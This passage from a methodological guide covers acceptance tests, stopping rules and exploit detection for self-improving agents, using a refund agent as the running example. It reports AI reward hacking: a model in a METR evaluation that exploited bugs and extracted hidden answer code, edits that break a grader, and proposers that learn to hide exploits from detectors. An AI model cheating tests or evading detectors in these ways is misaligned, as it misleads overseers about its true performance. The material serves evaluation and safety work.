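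μ and s are hard to estimate. After the first rewrite of a simple instruction, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's runs improved on the incumbent, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points depending on the model and task. They therefore estimated μ and s in pilot runs that scored every candidate on a large evaluation set. When they used a loop's own history instead, one early version of the rule estimated that all edits had the same, slightly positive effect. It then accepted candidates that had scored worse than the incumbent.

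### How PACE works

PACE, Shawn's method, lets the developer check the result after every scenario and stop early. The candidate starts with a stake of 1, which stays the same when both versions pass a scenario or both fail it. On every other scenario, PACE bets half the current stake on the candidate, so the stake is multiplied by 1.5 if only the candidate passes and by 0.5 if only the other version does. PACE accepts the candidate when the stake reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% error rate, and rejects it if the scenarios run out first.

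Seven straight wins bring the stake to 1.5⁷, or 17.1, which isn't enough. An eighth brings it to 25.6, and PACE accepts. After one loss, nine wins give only 19.2, so the candidate needs ten. The order of wins and losses does not affect the stake, so a short table covers the first few cases:

| Losses so far | Wins needed | Stake on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 11 | 21.6 |
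| 3 | 13 | 24.3 |
| 4 | 15 | 27.4 |

Checking an ordinary significance test repeatedly as results come in makes a false pass more likely, because each check gives a worthless candidate another chance to pass. If the refund developer applied McNemar's test after each scenario where the candidate and the current agent had different outcomes, and stopped at the first significant result, a worthless candidate would pass within 20 such scenarios about 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a single test at the end.

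PACE avoids this because its bets are fair when the candidate is no better. The stake is then equally likely to grow or shrink by 50%, so its expected value stays at 1 however long the betting continues. If the stake reaches 20 with probability p, stopping there would give an expected stake of at least 20 × p. This cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 5%. This bound is a case of Ville's inequality and holds whenever the developer chooses to stop.

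The drawback of PACE is that it misses many small improvements. The table below gives the chance that each rule accepts a single refund candidate if the candidate's result differs from the current agent's on exactly 20 of the 100 selection scenarios. With a true gain of four points, the candidate would win 12 of those 20 and lose 8 on average.

| Rule | Wins needed out of 20 | No true gain | True gain of 4 points | True gain of 10 points |
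|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 11 | 41% | 76% | 99% |
| McNemar, 5% level | 15 | 2% | 13% | 62% |
| McNemar, Bonferroni for 20 tests | 17 | 0.1% | 2% | 23% |
| PACE | As in the table above | 2% | 11% | 53% |

Shawn acknowledges this drawback and advises against using PACE when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a bad change.

### Shawn's experiments

Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters). A separate model rewrote their instructions. The loop selected changes using 40 development items, and Shawn audited each accepted change on 120 others. In the main experiment, the instructions for solving maths problems began with a deliberately harmful sentence, so each run contained one large improvement to find. Shawn ran each setting with five seeds.

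The greedy loops accepted 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, and the audit labelled 30% to 42% of them false. PACE accepted only one change in each run, the real improvement. With the 1.5B model, both rules ended with the same gain of 57 points. With the 3B model, PACE averaged 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied so much between seeds that Shawn does not claim a higher average for PACE. A fixed-size paired test did as well as PACE. The main advantage of stopping early was that PACE needed about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance.

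In another experiment, the models answered with some randomness and there was no large improvement to find. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, of which the audit labelled 72% to 100% false, while PACE accepted almost none. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points and the 3B model lost nothing, although the audit labelled every change accepted for the 3B model false.

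These results clearly show that greedy acceptance churns, but they are limited evidence that PACE will suit an agent like the refund agent. PACE made no false acceptances in the main experiment, but it accepted only five changes per model, so its true false-acceptance rate could be as high as 45%. The audit also counts a change as false if it makes no difference, and 120 items cannot reliably distinguish a small gain from none. Above all, an improvement of 57 points is easy to recognise. When Shawn planted a milder flaw, worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points on average, while greedy acceptance recovered all 18 but also accepted some harmful changes.

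### What happened over whole runs

Hu and Tang tested whether more careful rules lead to a better final agent. In a pre-registered study, they compared greedy acceptance, McNemar's test, select-then-confirm and a Bayesian rule based on pilot runs. The table gives the average held-out gain in points.

| Model and task | Selection items | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
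| 1.5B, TREC | 16 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 16 | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 16 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 16 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |
| 1.5B, TREC | 64 | 18.5 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 64 | 19.8 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 15.8 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 64 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 64 | −1.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −1.9 |

None of the rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below it on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, though both differences could be due to chance. McNemar's test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below greedy acceptance on TREC, where large improvements were possible.

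This is consistent with Shawn's finding that testing prevents bad acceptances. With 64 items, the greedy loops accepted 111 changes across the four settings, and 34 of them lowered held-out accuracy. McNemar's test let through only 28 changes, five of which lowered it. But the test also rejected useful changes, and in these runs the gains it missed were usually at least as large as the losses it prevented.

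The pre-registered runs did not include PACE. Hu and Tang tested its published version only on single decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision made the agent 0.47 points worse, while the average PACE decision made it 0.02 points better. PACE had no advantage with 128 items, where greedy decisions gained an average of 0.50 points and PACE decisions 0.43. In exploratory whole runs, they used a related method that adjusts the size of its bets. On TREC with 64 items, this method gained 16.0 points with the 1.5B model and 5.9 with the 7B model, while greedy acceptance gained 17.8 and 15.4. On Banking77 with the 1.5B model, it accepted nothing, while greedy acceptance lost 3.6 points. Each of these whole-run averages comes from only three runs.

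Wang, Xia and colleagues report the opposite result. They compared their rule with greedy acceptance on five benchmarks, using four models that edited a document of working instructions. Their rule had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 8.7 points. Comparing wins and losses without a significance test gave 6.2 of those points. But they report only one score per combination, with no error bars, and they tuned the rule's settings on held-out data. The edits may also have been more destructive than Hu and Tang's. On one benchmark, the greedy rule accepted edits that broke 39% to 46% of the tasks the agent had already solved, so a stricter rule had much more harm to prevent.

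### Why a lucky incumbent may protect the loop

A possible reason is lock-in, which would make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks. Suppose the refund incumbent has a true pass rate of 70% but scores 76% on the selection set because of luck. A candidate with a true rate of 72% and no luck will score 72% and be rejected. A candidate would need real improvement and luck that add up to more than six points to replace the incumbent. A significance test would add a further margin and reject still more real improvements. However, if candidates inherit the incumbent's luck, as small rewrites of it might, much of this extra strictness disappears.

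A small experiment by Hu and Tang fits the explanation. They drew a new selection set for every round, so the incumbent could not keep its lucky score. The loops accepted 33 changes over three runs, compared with 16 when the set was reused, and a larger share were harmful. The final gain was 14.4 points with new sets and 21.3 with the same set. But this was a single exploratory setting, and the loops with new sets also had fewer valid candidates per round.

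It is also unclear how many good changes the loop rejects because the incumbent's score was lucky. In rounds 11 to 20 of another set of runs, only 1.7% of candidates scored higher than the incumbent on the selection set, while 16% did so on held-out items. Most of those held-out gains could be noise, since only 2.3% of candidates beat the incumbent by more than 1.8 points, the standard error of the held-out comparison. The gap therefore does not establish that the loop missed many improvements, and Hu and Tang do not claim to have shown that lock-in caused the results.

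The refund developer's choice depends on when accepted changes go live. If nothing goes live until the developer has tested the final version on the holdout, greedy acceptance or a modest threshold is defensible, since a harmful edit mainly wastes time and a later edit may replace it. If each accepted version immediately handles customers' requests, a false promotion can do real damage, so a strict paired test is justified even though it misses some improvements.

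### Limiting errors over the whole run

PACE's guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so false promotions can still add up over 20 candidates. Even for a single candidate, the bets are guaranteed to be fair only on scenarios that were not used to write or choose it. Shawn studied the effect of reusing scenarios by experiment and found few false acceptances. Wang, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not control errors over a whole run either.

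Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, spreads a single error allowance over an unlimited series of tests. The k-th test receives

total allowance / [Z × k × log²(k + 1)],

where Z is a constant that makes all the shares add up to the total. From an allowance of 5%, the first test gets about 3.1% and the twentieth about 0.008%. If PACE used these levels, the twentieth candidate would need 24 straight wins. Under a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests it would need 15. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has little reason to use a schedule designed for an endless search.

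Sengupta warns that the method may reject changes indefinitely, and that nobody has proved it safe when the agent's own results shape the next proposal. Sengupta left it out of the main coding experiments because it was slow, so those results do not show how well it works. *SGM* (2025), which uses a similar allowance, presents only a short demonstration with a limited pool of candidates.

Such a limit holds only if each test's error rate is valid given everything that has already happened in the run. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows that fresh paired evaluations can achieve this, with an added margin for differences between the tests and real use. The refund developer does not have the resources to write fresh scenarios for all 20 candidates, but could write one extra set and save it for a candidate that would change the agent substantially.

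### When to end the search

The search ends when its budget runs out, but the plan can also end it earlier for lack of progress, commonly after a set number of rounds without an accepted change. That number has to suit the acceptance rule. Suppose every new refund candidate were a real four-point improvement, tested on fresh scenarios. By the figures above, greedy acceptance would reject three in a row about 1.5% of the time, while PACE would reject ten in a row about 32% of the time. Ten rounds without an accepted change would therefore be weak evidence that a search using PACE had run out of improvements.

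Late acceptances do not prove that a search was still making progress. In the *Scale and Selection* search that used 20 tasks, greedy acceptance promoted only two candidates in 30 rounds, the last of them in round 28. At least 13 consecutive rounds passed without a promotion, so a rule that stopped the search after ten such rounds would have ended it before the last change. That would have saved computing time with no apparent loss, because the final version did no better on held-out tasks than the original. In the search that used ten tasks, the last promotion came in round 27, and the final version was three points better than the original.

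How much further rewriting helps also depends on the starting instruction. When Hu and Tang started with a one-sentence instruction, the first round produced 38% to 54% of the final gain on TREC with the Qwen2.5 models, and essentially all of it with the newer Qwen3.5-4B. When they started the newer model with a competent instruction, only 5% of its later rewrites on TREC were improvements. The refund developer will therefore probably go long stretches without a useful candidate, and may want to use the remaining budget on a different kind of change.

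A developer can also stop searching because the remaining gains are too small for the selection set to detect. If two versions of the agent get different results on 20% of 100 scenarios, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 11 points. If the developer expects further edits to add no more than four points, the same chance of detecting a gain that small would require about 770 scenarios. Writing new scenarios would then be a better use of time than testing more candidates on the old ones.

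The developer should set these limits before the search starts, because it is tempting to allow a few more rounds when a candidate narrowly fails. If the search ends without an accepted change, the developer keeps the starting version.

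## Stopping runs that become unstable or exploit the test

Lack of progress is a reason to end a whole search. Other stopping rules end a single run, which is one training or test of one candidate. *Bayes Optimal Early Stopping Policies for Black-Box Optimization* (2019) gives the simple example of stopping a run if accuracy has not improved in the last ten steps.

A run may need to end because it has broken down, because further optimisation is making the agent worse, or because the agent has found a flaw in the test. Suppose the retailer later retrains the refund agent's model by reinforcement learning, saves a version (a checkpoint) every hour, and has its fraud team grade a sample of conversations from each one. The developer could write these rules into the plan:

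| Reason to stop | Trigger (invented thresholds) | Action | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | Invalid training loss, the same decision on over 95% of requests, or a standard deviation above 10 points across five seeds | End the run, keep its score in the average and look for the cause | Averaging only the runs that survived |
| Over-optimisation | The selection score rises over three checkpoints while the fraud team's grades fall | Return to the last checkpoint before the fall | Watching only the score that training raises |
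| Exploit | One confirmed pass without a correct refund decision | Halt the search, repair the test and rescore every version | Deleting the flagged run and carrying on |

### Unstable runs

Divergence is the easiest kind of instability to notice because the training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, climbs sharply or becomes an invalid number. Further training rarely helps, so the run can end at once.

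A collapsed model gives much the same output whatever the input, and its score may not show this. If 70 of the 100 selection scenarios call for a refusal, an agent that refuses everyone passes 70% of them, the same score as the original refund agent, so the trigger must count the agent's decisions as well as its passes. Prompt edits can cause a similar breakdown, in which the agent repeats one tool call until it reaches the step limit. The developer can detect this by counting the conversations that reach the limit.

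A wide spread across seeds is harder to judge because chance produces some spread by itself. On 100 independent scenarios, the unchanged refund agent's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of at most 4.6 points. A standard deviation of 10 points across five seeds would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. But testing only a few seeds can easily miss an occasional collapse. If 30% of training runs collapse, there is a 34% chance of seeing no collapse in three seeds and a 3% chance of seeing none in ten.

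Dropping failed runs makes an unstable method look better than it is. Suppose seven of ten seeds end at 80% and the other three collapse to 20%. The average is 62%, but dropping the three failures raises it to 80%. The median of all ten is also 80%, so reporting the median hides the failures too. If the failures are dropped, a rival method that reaches 70% on every seed looks ten points worse, although its true average is eight points higher. Restarting failed runs has a similar effect. If each collapsed run gets one more try with a new seed, the expected share of collapsed runs falls from 30% to 9%, and the expected average rises to 74.6%.

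The 80% figure can still be right for a product. If the retailer trains ten models, tests them and releases only one that works, its customers never use a collapsed model. The developer should then report that three of the ten runs failed, and count all ten in the search budget. But if the seeds only vary the conversations of one finished agent, customers will experience the bad runs too, and 62% is the relevant figure.

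### Pruning weak runs

Developers also stop runs that merely look weak, to spend the computing time on better ones. *Open Source Vizier* (2022) describes a version of median stopping that ends a run if its best score so far is below the median of the finished runs' average scores up to the same stage. Suppose five finished refund runs averaged 52, 55, 58, 60 and 61% over their first two hours. The median is 58%, so the rule would stop a new run whose best score after two hours is 56%, even if that run would eventually have reached 80%.

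*Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning* (2020) acknowledges this danger but reports that a simple median rule did at least as well as stopping based on predictions from linear and random forest models. Its developers considered always completing ten runs first, so that the median would rest on more than a few early results.

Successive halving tests many candidates briefly, drops the worse half, doubles the resources for the rest and repeats. The refund developer could train 16 candidates for one hour each, then the best eight for two hours each, the best four for four hours each and the best two for eight hours each. Each round uses 16 training hours, for a total of 64, compared with 128 for training all 16 candidates for eight hours. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) describes dropping 50% each time as a common choice.

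The saving depends on early rankings resembling final ones, as *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) points out. In *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best learning algorithm when the curves rarely crossed. It did so less often when they crossed frequently, and the loss from choosing the wrong algorithm was larger. Predicting how each curve will continue might prevent slow starters from being stopped too early, but the predictions need some complete curves to learn from. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (2025) found that, because of this requirement, the method did no better than ordinary successive halving given the same extra resources.

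Noise can remove good candidates even when no candidate starts slowly. Suppose one version of the refund agent is truly five percentage points better than another, and the two disagree on 20% of scenarios. If ties are split evenly, the better version will rank lower about 29% of the time after 25 scenarios and 13% of the time after 100. *ABC* (2018) compared successive halving, which prunes by current ranking, with a method that prunes using confidence intervals. The two were similarly fast, but halving lost 2% of accuracy on average and up to 8%, while pruning by confidence intervals lost 0.24% on average and always less than 1%.

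In a search over prompts, the slow starter is an edit that fixes one thing and breaks another. Wahi's system sends the cases broken by such an edit to the model that diagnoses failures, then asks the model that writes edits for a repair. After three failed repairs, it restores the last good prompt. This seems a sensible compromise for the refund search, provided every repaired version counts as a candidate.

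Pruning works for choosing a candidate but not for measuring a method's reliability. If the developer plans to report an average over ten seeds, each of the ten runs needs to either finish or receive a score by a rule fixed in advance.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A stable run can also go on too long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this with reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, the experiments used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. They then optimised a language model against a proxy while also recording the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

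The curves use a measure of how far the optimised model has moved from the original. This is d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, which gives KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. The fitted curves for the gold score are

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

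reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the method, the proxy's size and its training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gold score returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance in the first case and at about 2.7 times the peak distance in the second.

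With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gives these gains:

| Answers per question | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

More than half of the possible gain comes from the first four answers. The best-of-n curve is also flat near its peak, so the developer does not have to find the peak exactly. Stopping at a distance 30% too short or too long loses only 9% of the best gain.

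Finding the peak distance even roughly requires some true scores, because α and β differ between proxies. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. A limit on d derived from best-of-n cannot be used for reinforcement learning, which moved the model much further for the same improvement. However, the gold scores of language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty to the training objective, a common precaution, worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

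Later research found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the true score, and the curve from reinforcement learning fitted those scores well. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

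The original study found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one in which the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL. The gain has two separate ceilings. A model that stays within K of the original can only become so selective, and it can't do better on average than choosing the best of the answers that appear in the comparisons. The second ceiling rises very slowly with M, just as the best score among refund candidates rose slowly with their number.

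By this formula, a hundred times as many comparisons would raise the useful limit on KL by log 100, or 4.6. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by about 25%, ignoring constants. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The test doesn't measure any difference between the gold model's preferences and people's.

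If a language model grades the refund conversations, its grades are a proxy in the same sense, and the fraud team's grades can stand in for the true score. Wahi raises a warning whenever the pass rate rises on tuning cases but not on held-out cases. This warning is unreliable with small samples. By the earlier figures for greedy acceptance, the pass rate on 100 check scenarios would fail to rise 59% of the time if the new version were no better, and 24% of the time if it were four points better. One warning is a reason to investigate, and several in a row are a reason to stop the run. The check also needs its own scenarios, separate from the holdout.

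### Stopping without knowing the true score

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that needs a limit on how wrong the proxy can be, but no true scores. They paired a true reward with an imperfect proxy in small simulated environments, such as grids. Optimising the proxy made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of their experiments.

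Their explanation is geometric. They describe an agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward function then has a direction in which it rises fastest, and the angle between two such directions measures how much the rewards disagree. Training first moves the policy straight in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. When the policy reaches the boundary of what is possible, it has to turn and follow that boundary. The proxy reward still rises after the turn, but the true reward may start to fall.

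Let θ be the largest angle the developer believes could separate the true reward from the proxy. The rule is to stop at the first step where

increase in proxy reward / change in policy < sin θ × size of the proxy reward.

If a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. The true reward's direction could differ from the proxy's by up to θ, so the true reward is sure to rise only while φ + θ is below 90 degrees, or equivalently while cos φ > sin θ. Training therefore stops when the proxy's rate of increase drops below 50% of its maximum if θ is 30 degrees, or below 17% if θ is 10 degrees.

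The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. This loss occurs because the rule ends training as soon as any possible true reward would fall, although most would still be rising. Since the fall happened in only about a fifth of the experiments, the rule often stopped runs in which the true reward would not have fallen. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

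The guarantee also depends on θ. If the real angle is larger than the developer assumed, the result can be as bad as having no rule. The proof that the stopping point is the best one in the worst case holds only if the proxy's gain per unit of change shrinks throughout training. Otherwise, the rule still prevents the fall but may stop at a poor point. Measuring the change in policy also takes a lot of computation outside small environments.

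The refund developer can use the same idea, but without the guarantee. Suppose two candidates each gain three points, one by winning four scenarios and losing one, the other by winning 22 and losing 19. The first has changed little, but the second has changed the agent's behaviour almost everywhere and deserves a closer look before the search continues from it.

Developers can also stop a run when a detector finds reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward through shortcuts. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used such a detector to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. GPT-4, the only judge, preferred the resulting model to one trained with a standard reward model, with or without a KL penalty. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main directions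 of the parameter updates changed much more in reward-hacking runs than in clean ones. Restricting updates to directions from a clean run delayed the shortcuts in mathematical reasoning tasks. Only developers who train the model and have a clean run for comparison can use these changes to decide when to stop.

### How to find an exploit

Finding an exploit requires evidence other than the score. The simplest check for made-up reference numbers is to look up each number in the payment records. The search should stop if even one passing result has no matching refund.

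Invalid output also needs a check. Wahi had one model rate code from 1 to 5 while another rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The rating model then returned text without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each missing value. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the original ratings, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system then promoted the broken version. Counting missing ratings as failures would have prevented this.

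Wahi also recommends canary cases, which an agent can pass only by cheating. In the refund suite, one scenario could disable the payment system, so that no valid reference number exists. An agent that passes it has found a flaw in the test. A canary takes few resources to run, but it detects only the kinds of cheating its author thought of.

Reading transcripts can reveal unexpected exploits. If 10% of an agent's passes involve an exploit, a random sample of 20 passes has an 88% chance of including at least one. If only 2% do, the chance is 33%, and the developer would have to read about 150 transcripts to raise it to 95%. It is more efficient to start with the scenarios that the candidate passes and the incumbent fails, since an exploit that explains the gain has to appear there. If there are nine such scenarios, the developer needs to read only nine transcripts carefully.

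A test's own limits can hide some losses. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that each update in a series can raise the agent's score under a time limit while making the agent worse. Suppose the refund agent can solve 20 scenarios but takes too long on all of them, so its timed score is 0. The first update makes it fast on one scenario and unable to solve another. Its timed score rises to 1, while the number it could solve with unlimited time falls to 19. After ten such updates, both numbers are 10.

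The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. It can happen without cheating or noise, even when the acceptance rule correctly identifies a higher timed score every time. Speed still has value if customers won't wait. Moser and colleagues suggest re-evaluating occasionally with a larger budget. The refund developer could test the starting version and the incumbent with twice the usual time limit after every five candidates, and stop if the incumbent is clearly worse. It is not yet known how quickly such losses could build up if the proposer adapts to the re-testing schedule.

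### How to score a run that cheated

The developer also has to decide how to count a run that exploits the test in the final figure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this choice in June when estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

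| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

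Counting cheating runs as successes measures how often the model passes by any means, while counting them as failures measures how often it completes the task within the rules. The second measure may understate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the runs can bias the results, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several informative long tasks.

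How a developer counts exploits can decide whether a candidate wins. Suppose the current refund agent legitimately passes 75 of 100 scenarios, while a candidate legitimately passes 70, fails 20 and exploits the script in 10. The candidate scores 70% if exploits count as failures, 80% if they count as passes and 78% if the developer discards them. It beats the current agent under two of the three rules, so a developer who chooses the rule after seeing these numbers can also choose whether the candidate wins.

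For the refund search, the plan should count confirmed exploits as failures and state who confirms them, because a mistaken flag would lower the score of an agent that did not cheat. After repairing the script, the developer can rerun the affected scenarios for every version to learn what the agents can do without the exploit. The prompts and task wording should stay the same for all versions, since METR believes both can affect how often a model cheats. The log should keep the stopped runs and their original scores.

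### Whether discarding flagged runs selects for hidden exploits

When a search discards the runs that a detector flags, the only exploits left are those the detector missed. The search might therefore end up with an agent that exploits the test in ways nobody can see.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 possible refund candidates use an exploit, and a detector flags 80% of these and 5% of the honest ones. After the developer discards the flagged candidates, 760 honest and 40 exploiting ones remain, so the share of exploiting candidates has fallen from 20% to 5%. All 40 are hard to detect, but they were already in the original group, so discarding the others did not create any new hidden exploits.

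The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes the same argument about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. It supposes that 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, that 90% of aligned models pass a test, and that 90% of misaligned ones fail it. A developer who tries ideas at random until a model passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one, because aligned and misaligned models are equally likely to turn up and pass (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). But if the developer trains a model to pass, the chance probably stays near 10%, since a small change can make a misaligned model pass. The benefit of random retrying also depends on how common aligned models are to begin with. If only 1% are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, retrying raises the chance only to 2%.

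A refund search falls between these cases. If the proposer receives the detector's reasons for flagging a candidate and can revise it, some revisions will hide the exploit instead of removing it. Suppose half of the 160 flagged exploits pass the detector after revision, and all honest candidates eventually pass. Then 120 of the 920 survivors, or 13%, use an exploit. Wahi's system runs this risk because the model that writes edits retains the objections to its earlier drafts, so a long series of retries could lead it to write edits that satisfy the reviewer instead of improving the agent. The limit of three attempts reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

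Choosing the highest scorer raises the chance of selecting an exploit above 5%, because that figure applies to a survivor picked at random and a useful exploit raises the score. Among 20 candidates drawn at random from the original 1,000, the chance that at least one has an exploit that the detector misses is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. If the exploit is worth 20 points, that candidate will probably win. Without the detector, the chance that at least one of the 20 uses an exploit is 99%, so discarding flagged runs still helps, but the proportional reduction is much smaller than the fall from 20% to 5% for a random pick.

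A second detector that also catches 80% of exploits would reduce the 56% to 15% if its misses were independent of the first one's, but it would add nothing if it missed the same exploits. Candidates from one proposer may also share a single exploit, in which case drawing more of them doesn't help. A comment on the Alignment Forum post raises the same problem with training ideas that tend to succeed or fail together. The refund developer should therefore repair the test after the first confirmed exploit rather than just ask for another candidate.

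Fully automatic detection also has a theoretical limit. Moser and colleagues prove that if programs can run for any length of time and can use the test, no automatic test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. They construct a program that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. Time limits rule out such a program, but they don't prevent the gradual loss described earlier. The proof does not apply to human review.

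A reply to the Alignment Forum post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some checks are more useful in training and others are more useful held in reserve, because the checks left out of training determine what the developer can still measure. The refund developer can tell the proposer that every reference number must exist in the payment records, since a candidate can satisfy this rule only by issuing real refunds. The fraud team's transcript reviews are more useful if the proposer never sees them.

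## Opening the holdout, and reusing it

When the search ends, the refund developer freezes the final version's prompts, tools, code, model and settings. The developer then runs the starting version and the frozen version once each on the 200 holdout scenarios, with the reserved seeds and the same limits on steps and cost. The starting version needs a new run even though the developer measured it before the search, because the hosted model or the simulated customers may have changed since. The developer reports the gain from this one comparison, whatever it is.

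### Reporting the gain

Suppose the final version passes 24 holdout scenarios that the starting version fails, and fails 16 that the starting version passes. The net gain is 8 out of 200, or four points. With a correlation of 0.1 within families, as in the earlier calculations, the standard error is 4.3 points and the 95% interval runs from about −4.5 to 12.5.

The developer can get the standard error without assuming a correlation by working out the gain in each of the 20 families and dividing the standard deviation of those gains by √20. This allows for any dependence between scenarios in the same family.

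If the selection set showed a gain of nine points, the developer reports both figures, nine on the selection set and four on the holdout, with the interval. The developer can still adopt the new version if the interval includes zero. Four points is the best estimate from scores that had no part in choosing that version, so if both versions cost the same to run, the new one is the better choice. For an agent that is slower or approves refunds more readily, the developer may want stronger evidence and can require the whole interval to be above zero. The plan should state that requirement before the holdout is opened, because once the result is known it is easy to pick the rule that gives the preferred answer.

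### When the gain vanishes

Now suppose the final version wins 20 holdout scenarios and loses 20. The developer reports a measured gain of zero, with its interval, and keeps the starting version unless the new one has another advantage, such as lower cost.

The developer can look for the cause without using the holdout again by rerunning the selection scenarios with new seeds, as described earlier. Reading the holdout transcripts would reveal more, but it would turn the holdout into a development set, and the next search would need a new holdout.

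A developer who tunes a little more and opens the holdout again is using it as a selection set. Even if nobody reads a transcript, the decision to continue depended on the holdout score, since the developer would have stopped had the score been good. Suppose the developer does this five times and none of the five versions is better than the starting one. If half of the error variance is specific to each version, the highest of the five holdout gains will average 3.6 points. A developer who reopens the holdout should report every opening and every result, and treat the last score as a selection score.

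### A cheap audit

A developer without 200 spare scenarios can still check the apparent gain from a search. Hu and Tang tested small audits on 151 tuning runs with 16 selection items each. They compared the starting instruction with the one the loop had reached after 19 rounds. To simulate an audit, they split their 600 held-out items at random, drew the audit items from one half and used the other half to measure the true gain.

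The gains the loops reported were 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error (the typical size of an error in either direction) of 15.5 points. Scoring the two instructions on 64 unused items removed the bias and cut the root-mean-square error to 5.7 points. This audit takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that the search uses to score candidates.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Error, 16 selection items | Error, 64 selection items | Error, 256 selection items |
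|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own report | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Loop's own report, shrunk | 0 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit of 16 items | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit of 64 items | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit of 128 items | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

(Errors are root-mean-square errors in percentage points.)

The audit helps most when the selection set is small. With 256 selection items, the loop's reported score was still 1.8 points too high on average, but its total error was smaller than that of a 64-item audit, because the chance error from using only 64 items outweighed the bias the audit removed. A developer with a large selection set therefore needs a large holdout to get a more accurate score than the loop reports.

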